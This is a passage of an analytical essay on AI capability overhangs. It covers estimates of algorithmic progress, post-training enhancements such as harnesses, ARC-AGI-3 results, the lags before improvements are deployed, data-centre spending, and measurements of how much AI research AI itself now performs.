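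| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |

On these figures, two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress. This looks like a field in which the largest discovery dominates the total no matter how many people work on it, and Christiano's argument is weakest in such fields.

However, the projection extrapolates from LSTM runs of fewer than 10¹⁷ operations to about 10²², roughly 100,000 times as many. A small error in the estimate of how fast the LSTM improves with size would greatly change the total. The researchers also admit that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the general idea persuasive but warns against relying too heavily on one paper.

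Concentrated progress can also arrive gradually. The Transformer's advantage depends on scale, so part of it reached the frontier only as developers bought more computers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a modern Transformer beats an LSTM by a factor of about 77 at 2017 computing levels. At a threefold improvement each year, that would be roughly four years of progress. But the original Transformer lacked later refinements, and in its first prominent test, translating English into German, it beat the previous best score by about two points on a 100-point scale.

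Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved the models as much as using 12 times as much computing, while better designs were equivalent to only 3.7 times as much. Developers made many of the gains from data by filtering web pages more carefully, which tends to produce a series of modest improvements. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less in large models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text along with good.

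Beren Millidge (2025) suggests in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that test scores may exaggerate algorithmic progress, because newer models were trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions meant to raise their benchmark scores. Older models were trained mostly on random web pages. If Millidge is right, part of the improvement came from developers' choice of training data.

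### Why estimates of the yearly rate differ

Published estimates of how fast methods improve range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Data and model design in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected inventions, projected to frontier scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Test scores of frontier models | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
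| Epoch AI | One researcher's best guess, including post-training | 10 times (range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | Computing needed to match an earlier score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three further sources that agree on a rate of three to four times.

Ho and colleagues first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score. They then assumed that the score depends on training computing and the quality of the methods:

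Ability = k × log(training computing) + quality of methods

The value k is the benefit from more computing. Models in the same family share the same methods, so k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each family. The average k was 0.168, and the quality term rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The yearly gain is therefore a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

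The result is very sensitive to k, because if computing helps less than estimated, better methods must explain more of the progress. The estimate of k comes from only 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama. Using the second generation alone gives a result of about four times a year, and Llama 3.1 gives about 20 times.

An analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took a more direct approach. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, the analyst found the first model to reach that score and the later models that reached it with less computing, then drew a line through them. The computing needed fell sixteenfold a year on the median line and about sixtyfold on a weighted average. One model from the Chinese company Alibaba beat another from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the training computing.

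The individual lines ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic objected in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that newer models may have trained specifically for benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training because they use more computing for each answer. The analyst's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with a range from 2 to 200. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method, got a median of about ten, and considered it unreliable.

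Much of the difference comes from what each estimate measures. MIRI's figure is for catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier because the developer knows the goal is achievable and can train on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI cites an early case in which a small model kept 97 per cent of a larger one's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. The estimates from Gundlach's group and from Patel and Han exclude this kind of copying and post-training. Patel and Han also worked at a scale too small for some methods to show their full value.

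Even high catch-up rates are little evidence of whether the frontier moves smoothly, because they measure how long a lead lasts. If the computing needed to match a given model falls 20-fold a year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing would need about nine months to match the leader's current model. If it falls threefold a year, the rival would need about 25 months. In either case, the leader could have reached that level in one large step.

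### Weak first versions and quick copying

People who expect gradual progress can reply that overlooked improvements usually start out weak, and that rivals copy them before they have much effect.

| Improvement | Possible from | Published | Cost of a first test | Time until rivals followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling to GPT-3's size | 2018 or 2019 | May 2020 | about $15 million | 11 to 15 months |
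| Chinchilla's balance | 2020 | March 2022 | about $9 million at full size | 11 months |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2020 | January 2022 | a few dollars | days or weeks |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | perhaps 2023 | September 2024 | perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars | 2 to 4 months |

The table includes only ideas that worked and that the field eventually noticed. Many other neglected ideas were not worth pursuing, and nobody can list a good idea that the whole field is still missing. The delays of about one to two years are therefore a poor guide to how long a good idea can go unnoticed.

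The reply works best for chain-of-thought prompting, because game players were already sharing a cruder version, anyone could copy the published one, and the best score on the main test at first rose by only two points.

Only half of the reply holds for GPT-3. OpenAI had published weaker versions of the same idea, GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019, so the rest of the industry had two years' notice. But rivals with far more money still took about a year to respond to GPT-3. That counts against the claim that investors fund an idea as soon as a weak version shows promise.

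Chinchilla had no weak first version. Once DeepMind knew the right balance between model size and training data, it could apply it to a full-size model straight away, and other developers took most of a year to follow. The jump was small because the mistake it corrected was small. If methods improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, the correction was equivalent to only about seven months of progress. The gain would have been larger if developers had followed the old rule for several more years while their training runs grew.

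Reasoning models are the hardest case to classify. Zelikman's experiment was a weak early version, and rivals caught up with OpenAI within months. But OpenAI's large gain on the AIME came in a single announcement, and the quick copying that followed did not make it less sudden. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, or about two years of progress at a threefold gain per year.

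The step looks much smaller on a broader measure. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their ability score from the start of September 2024, just before o1 appeared. The projection only slightly underestimated the following year's frontier models, although the trend had already steepened in spring 2024. Because the score averages many skills, the leap in mathematics had little effect on it.

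## Capabilities left unused in models already trained

A trained model can become more capable without another expensive training run. Its developer, or in many cases anyone with access to it, can give it tools, a better prompt or harness, more attempts at each question, or a short round of extra training. Researchers call these techniques post-training enhancements.

### Measuring gains in training compute

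Gains on different tests are hard to compare, since five extra points on a mathematics exam may be worth more than five on a trivia quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement as a given enhancement.

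Compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to match the enhanced model without the enhancement ÷ training compute of the model itself

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1 per cent of the compute of the original training. If that training had cost $1 million, the fine-tuning would have cost $1,000, while a larger model of the same ability would have cost more than $20 million. On general question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with about seven times its compute, which supports only a gain of more than seven.

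Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | more than 20 on some tests | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | more than 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
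| Choosing between solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 attempts | more than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the enhancements it covered improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. But several of the enhancements make every answer much more expensive, so a company may know about them and still decide not to pay for them.

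Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments for the survey but took their figures from other researchers' papers, which sometimes compared models that differed in more than the enhancement. They put little weight on any single estimate but thought the set as a whole was informative. Researchers also tend to publish the techniques that work, so the average attempt probably gains less than the survey suggests. The gains cannot be multiplied together, because nobody knew how well they combine or whether they hold up in larger models. Some gains were also very narrow: training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its instruction-following more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but did not improve its results on many other language tests.

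### What later studies measured

Almost a year after OpenAI released o1, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measured the gain from reasoning training in the same unit. The researchers fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's ordinary models, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Across tests and models, the estimates ranged from one to 100 times, with a central value of about ten.

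In Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the extra training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, and the longer thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, so these figures are rough too. Controlled experiments exist mainly for methods used in the main training run. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, for instance, compares small versions of GPT-2 trained with and without several improvements.

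The longest record on harnesses comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best model in a simple harness with the best model in the best harness built by outsiders, using a set of real software problems called SWE-bench. In late 2024, the better harness raised the success rate by almost 40 per cent. New models in a simple harness had not matched the previous generation's best combination of model and harness, so on this test a good harness improved results more than a new generation of models did. The gap has since narrowed. UK AISI can't tell whether harnesses now matter less, the test has become too easy, or harness builders haven't caught up with the newest models.

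More running time also helps older models. UK AISI tested models on hacking tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens, far more than usual, and a tool that condensed the history so that the model could keep track of it. Both older and newer models succeeded substantially more often, though the newer ones made better use of the larger budget. The older models could therefore have done this work earlier if someone had paid for the longer runs.

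### Whether base models could already reason

If reinforcement learning improves reasoning only by drawing out what a base model can already do, the base models of 2023 and 2024 had a large unused ability. They had less unused ability if the training creates new ability.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

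Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in only 2 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Someone who looked only at first attempts would think the model could barely solve the problem.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 80 per cent of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on the first attempt has risen from 5 to 40 per cent. Given 128 attempts at each, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one.

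Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts at each. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart did. Lucky guesses explain little of this advantage. The researchers read the base model's working on 25 of the hardest school-mathematics questions it had answered correctly, and in 24 cases at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add reasoning that the base model lacked.

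Being right once in 50 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run each attempt against tests, but a patient given 50 different diagnoses has no similar way to tell which is right. Reinforcement learning made an ability that had been expensive and hard to use work on the first attempt. On this evidence, the base models had an overhang, but using it in most jobs required a training method as well as a bigger budget.

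The result may not hold for longer training. Yue and colleagues studied fairly small models and suggest that more training, or practice at tasks with many steps, might produce new reasoning. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that a small model trained for much longer than usual solved problems that its base model failed at no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can give a model abilities its base model lacks, in this case by presenting problems in a planned order. Developers have put far more computing power into reinforcement learning since the first reasoning models, so the test on small models is better evidence about the overhang of 2024 than about the overhang of 2026.

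### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to play unfamiliar games on a coloured grid without being told the rules or the goal. Its score, from 0 to 100, depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness.

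| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The better harness, the Provider Adapter, was also cheaper at every setting. Astra did better in it with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

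The main difference is memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and summarises old material. With these two changes, OpenAI raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the 25 public games, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

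Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, made the changes one at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The model averaged 9 points in the Standard harness and 72 in the Provider Adapter. Replacing deletion with summaries raised its score to 63, even though the harness still discarded the private reasoning. When he then removed a sentence inviting the model to write notes for itself, the score fell to 36, and restoring the private reasoning raised it to 72. He counted only one run of each version per game, and two runs of the same version on one game scored 58 and 18. He had also picked games with a large gap. The experiment makes it plausible that summaries and notes can produce much of the gain, but the exact shares could easily change.

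Astra's two scores show that a simple choice about memory can make a test miss much of what a model can do. Davidson and colleagues had proposed a safety buffer against such underestimates, in which protective measures start before a model's tested abilities look dangerous.

ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, already used both settings, and any developer could switch them on. Most of the gap was between the test setup and the products, so it does not show that OpenAI had overlooked 37 points of ability.

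The harness doesn't account for all of Astra's progress either. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, still far above Sol's score. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal conditions and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

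More elaborate harnesses are better evidence of an overhang. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes one from Symbolica AI in which a coordinating model never plays but sends out helpers that report back in short summaries. This harness solved the three games then public. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (July 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a small program to simulate each game, corrected it whenever a prediction failed, and used it to plan. The model scored 85.1 per cent on the public games, compared with 13.3 per cent in the official harness.

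NVIDIA also says that another of its systems raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30 to 100 per cent. The two scores may not be comparable, because the 100 per cent was on public games, while the 30 per cent matches the verified score in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which comes from games that outsiders can't study. Even so, gains of this size without any change to the model are hard to explain unless the model already had much of the ability.

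### Why cheap gains can remain

Even when such gains require little computing, companies competing for profit may not have made them yet, because the labor often costs more than the computing. Someone has to study how a model fails at a particular task, decide what it should remember, build tools and test the result, and there are far more possible tasks than people to do this.

Models can't yet reliably improve their own harnesses. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write 27 harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and revise each one twice after seeing its results on five games. The revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on those five games but by only 2.8 on twenty others, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Scores rose on 13 of the twenty and fell on seven. The models never chose to keep an earlier version, even when it had scored better.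 With some of the same models, harnesses developed under human guidance reached 100 on all the public games. Lehmann and Vahdati note that the human-guided systems also kept a fuller record of play, so their advantage doesn't come only from human judgement.

A tailored harness may also have little time to repay its cost. Suppose one costs $200,000 to build and earns an extra $50,000 a month. It breaks even after four months, but if a new model can do the job without it after three, the builder loses $50,000. A company that foresees this will forgo the gain. On ARC-AGI-3, an elaborate harness took Sol to 85.1 per cent in July 2026, and by early September Astra had scored 99.9 per cent with settings that any customer could use. The harness therefore gave a lead of only one or two months on this test, though a good one can sometimes be reused with the next model.

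Many small gains of this kind could add up to a large reserve. If tailored harnesses for 10,000 specialised jobs would each earn $100,000 before the next model arrived but cost $200,000 to build, no company would build them, and $1 billion of possible earnings would go unearned. If AI could build each harness for $20,000, all 10,000 would become profitable at the same time. Astra may be close to making this realistic, at least for games. Lehmann and Vahdati report that the harnesses it built for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6.

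### How much better harnesses could still add

In 2025, a researcher who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture argued online that AI was probably already in an overhang, and that this was bad. He said companies were racing to build the next model before they had explored the last one. Most of GPT-3's known abilities were discovered after its release, and he expected the same of newer models. If so, a safety rule triggered when a model passes some dangerous threshold may take effect much too late.

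Several readers doubted that the reserve of unused capability was large or growing. One thought it had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4 because reinforcement learning now drew out much of what was easy to reach, though he allowed that messy jobs without a clear right answer might be an exception. He also guessed that a vast amount of running time might produce abilities otherwise expected 6 to 12 months later, but too expensively to be practical. Another asked for one useful task that current models could do only with better handling. The Conjecture researcher replied that people would know much more about using today's models in three years, just as they had learned to use earlier ones, so failing to think of an example now proved little. That is a fair point, but it makes his claim hard to test until then.

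A reader suggested a better test, which was whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones if used to their full potential. Much of the argument then was about coding products such as Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. The Conjecture researcher thought their harnesses made models much better at programming. A sceptic replied that Claude Opus 4 solved 67 per cent of SWE-bench with little more than command-line access, compared with 74 per cent in a fuller setup.

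METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) supports the sceptic. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A METR researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with the same models in METR's own general-purpose harnesses. When he resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7 per cent of the samples, no better than chance, and Codex did so in 14.5 per cent. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

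The commercial products may still be better in ordinary use, because companies design them for a programmer who checks in and corrects mistakes, while METR leaves the model to work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world programming came from Claude Code and Codex. If so, a test without a human user would miss part of that improvement.

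Harnesses probably matter less for coding than for ARC-AGI-3, because a coding model that forgets what is in a file can open it again, while a model that loses the rules it has worked out for a game has to start over. In a separate experiment, Lencevicius had a small OpenAI model use a fact it had seen earlier but the harness had since deleted. When the model could look the fact up again, it succeeded in all 200 trials. When it couldn't, it succeeded in 15, which is slightly worse than guessing.

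AI companies also earn a great deal of money from coding and do much of their training on it, so if the profit argument is right, fewer easy gains should remain there than in work that earns them little. When Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop, the model made many mistakes, and the company thought better prompts and business tools would probably have prevented a lot of them.

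## Delays between finding an improvement and using it at scale

A company that has found an improvement still has to test it, train a model with it and release that model. Until then, the improvement is part of the overhang, even if the company has a strong financial incentive to use it.

### From an idea to a released model

Researchers try a new way of training language models on a small model first, because small tests are cheap and quick. The best figures for this stage come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy in the shortest time. According to The Decoder's account of a METR study, 82 improvements made training in the contest 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1 per cent of extra speed took about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate,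 the whole gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's working time. METR considers the 16-hour figure very uncertain.

An improvement that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so developers test it at several sizes before they risk an expensive training run. Companies seldom publish how long this testing takes, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs.

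The final training run takes weeks or months. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, in just under two months on 2,048 chips. Developers can't easily change the design once a run has started, so an improvement that is ready a week late may have to wait for the next run. If a developer starts a new base model every six months, improvements wait three months on average, even if testing takes no time.

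There is also a delay between training a model and releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months on further training and safety tests before releasing it in March 2023. Its staff may have had GPT-6 Astra for only five or six weeks before customers did.

| Stage | Best available evidence | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Small test | NanoGPT speedrun | about 16 hours of work per 1% gained |
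| Larger tests | a guess, for lack of published figures | 1 to 3 months |
| Full training run | DeepSeek-V3 | just under 2 months |
| Release | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4 | 5 or 6 weeks to 7 months |

These stages take between four months and a year in total. Some improvements skip most of them. A better harness needs no training and can reach users within days, and reinforcement learning can start from an existing base model. But a new architecture or mix of training data has to go through every stage.

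### How a delay becomes an unused gain

If every improvement takes the same time to reach users, the size of the unused gain depends only on that delay and on how fast methods improve:

Unused gain = yearly growth factor ^ (lag in years)

If methods become three times as efficient each year and take six months to reach a released model, the methods now in testing are 3^0.5, or about 1.7, times as efficient as those in use. The sixtyfold estimate is for catching up with earlier models, so it is an extreme case here.

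| Lag | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 7.7 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 6 times | 60 times |

A constant lag leaves a larger gap as progress speeds up. To keep the gap at 1.7 times, developers would have to cut the lag from six months to 3.7 months if progress were sixfold a year, and to 1.6 months if it were sixtyfold.

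A long delay between finding improvements and releasing them causes a jump only if the delay suddenly shrinks. If every improvement arrives six months late, released models still improve threefold a year. But a developer that cut the delay from six months to one would release five months of progress at once.

The jump would be bigger if research had recently sped up. Suppose that six months ago researchers went from making threefold progress a year to making sixfold progress, but users have so far seen only the old rate. Releasing the whole backlog at once would bring a 2.4-fold gain, or nearly ten months of progress at the old rate.

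The formula overstates the gap when developers are late to adopt only one idea. While they overlooked Chinchilla's balance of model size and data, they kept using other discoveries, so they missed only the 3.7-fold gain from correcting that balance.

The same arithmetic applies to hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If every new chip sat idle for six months, the world would own 1.8 times as much computing power as it was using. If new methods also went unused for six months, and methods improved threefold a year, the combined gap would be a factor of about 3.1.

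The overhang includes chips that have arrived and lack only electricity, but not money tied up in a data centre that opens in two years. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he had chips in stock that he couldn't plug in because powered buildings weren't ready.

### Spending since 2021

In 2021 Christiano estimated that AI research spending was roughly $10 billion a year. He said his case would be weaker if spending jumped from $100 billion over AI's entire history to $1 trillion in a single year.

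Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which build most of the large data centres, is the best public guide to what happened next. It was roughly $150 billion in 2023 and $230 billion in 2024. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a Financial Times count of $410 billion for 2025 and about $725 billion planned for 2026. These totals aren't directly comparable with Christiano's, because they include warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and machines that answer customers' questions, and leave out researchers' salaries and spending by every other company.

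The spending figures are still good enough for Christiano's test. In his scenario, one year's spending is ten times everything spent before. The four companies plan to spend slightly less in 2026 than they did in the previous three years combined, and 1.8 times what they spent in 2025. If hardware rose in proportion, that would be about 0.8 of a doubling, equivalent to about ten months of software progress by Christiano's estimate or two and a half months by Yudkowsky's. Either way, the companies would add the hardware over a year as their buildings open. The increase in spending is enormous, but it isn't the jump that Christiano said would count against his view.

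A single company could make a faster leap by using its existing chips differently. If OpenAI had raised the share of research computing for final runs from 10 to 40 per cent in 2024, it could have trained with four times the computing power without buying anything. Those two doublings would be worth two years of progress by Christiano's estimate or six months by Yudkowsky's. But OpenAI would have had to cut a third of its experiments, which would have slowed its later progress. Companies do shift computing this quickly for other purposes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

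### Davidson's wake-up and the limits on construction

Tom Davidson, who also led the survey of post-training enhancements, published a model of AI takeoff in 2023 that includes a sudden change in investment. At first, a few risk-tolerant investors fund AI, and computing grows at its existing rate. At "wake-up", everybody realises how important AI is, and spending starts to grow as fast as munitions spending did in wartime, or as fast as the chip industry did in its best years. Davidson guessed that wake-up would come around 2034, and he gave it a single date mainly to keep the model simple. Heavy investment in AI actually began about a decade earlier and built up over several years.

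Wake-up makes computing grow faster but doesn't instantly add to the amount, so the trend bends upwards without a sudden jump. Suppose computing had been tripling every year and starts growing fivefold a year. In the first month it rises by 14 per cent instead of 10. After a year it is 1.7 times what the old trend would have given, which puts it between five and six months ahead of that trend.

To cause a sudden jump, investors would have to find idle machines to rent or buy. They can raise money in weeks, but a new chip factory takes years to build, and a large data centre may wait years for a connection to the grid. Until supply catches up, more money mostly raises prices. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks the price of computing might be rising, which would be expected if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. Rising budgets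 alone would have the same effect, so we can't tell from higher prices which is happening.

Construction can be quick when a builder avoids the usual obstacles. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI fitted out its first large data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines. Other projects have been cancelled after local opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 such cancellations in America in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth in three years. The $85 billion is about 12 per cent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone, so cancellations have slowed the expansion but have not come close to stopping it.

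Scarce hardware keeps idle computing from building up, but it could let unused methods build up instead. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better methods help only if there is enough computing to run them:

Ability = (methods or computing, whichever is smaller) × computing

Suppose 10 units of methods and 10 of computing give an ability of 100. Doubling the quality of the methods leaves ability at 100, because the better methods have no effect until new machines arrive. If computing then also doubles, ability rises to 400, compared with 200 if the methods hadn't improved.

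Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to think that few such methods accumulate. A company has no incentive to look for a method that needs computers nobody has built, and couldn't check that it worked. Researchers who expected a long shortage of computing power would look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. This fits Christiano's view that people search where the profit is. The argument applies less well to methods that turn out to do more than anyone was looking for. The Transformer's inventors wanted better translation, but its advantage over older designs kept growing with scale for years afterwards.

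### Release dates and public steps

Even steady progress inside a company reaches the public in steps. If a company's models improve by 15 points a year and it releases one every four months, each release will be 5 points better than the last, which is only four months of ordinary progress. Larger steps appear when the company holds some models longer than others before releasing them.

OpenAI staff may have had Astra for five or six weeks before the company began releasing it on 3 September 2026. This estimate is based on an OpenAI chart, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), of how much the company's median researcher spent on AI per day. Spending was close to zero in February, reached about $150 in June and stayed there into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that this last rise began when staff got access to the model later released as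 Astra. However, the chart measures spending, so a more expensive model would raise the figure even if researchers gave it no more work than before.

Claude Mythos Preview took longer to reach the public. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and found that it could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic announced the model in April but gave it only to selected organisations, and METR added it to its public chart in May. Someone who tracked only publicly available models would have missed it and seen its abilities arrive months later in a different model.

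A company can use a model in its own research before selling it, so the wait before release delays customers and rivals but not the company's next round of improvements. If AI is speeding up AI research, it is doing so through models that outsiders can't yet test, and a rival that judges the leading company by its latest product will underestimate what the company can do.

### How much AI research AI already does

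In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its own models perform. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

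According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method that would let others compare their figures. The index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. Research would be only 1.35 times as fast if the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, and no faster if supervising Claude took as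 long as doing the work.

From August to October 2026, METR worked with Anthropic to try to measure directly how fast the company was improving its models. It interviewed staff, saw results for unreleased models and concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's estimate from the company's own benchmark index as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR widened the range to 1.3–3. It didn't think that faster growth in computing explained the speed-up. It attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

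The benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drove the speed-up could show others how to go faster. If he is right, Anthropic has methods that its rivals don't have but would use.

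For now, nearly everything known about automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this information patchy in *When AI Builds AI* and warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Whether automation shortens the delay

Automated research could shrink the overhang by speeding up the testing of improvements, or enlarge it by producing more improvements than a company can use. The size of the overhang depends on the pace of research multiplied by the lag between finding an improvement and using it. If research goes twice as fast, the lag has to halve to keep the overhang the same size.

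Halving the lag is difficult because AI speeds up some stages much more than others. Suppose the six-month lag consists of two months of coding and four months of training runs, human review and safety tests. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the lag falls to 4.2 months. If the pace of research has meanwhile doubled, so that the yearly gain is ninefold instead of threefold, the unused gain rises from 1.7-fold to about 2.2-fold.

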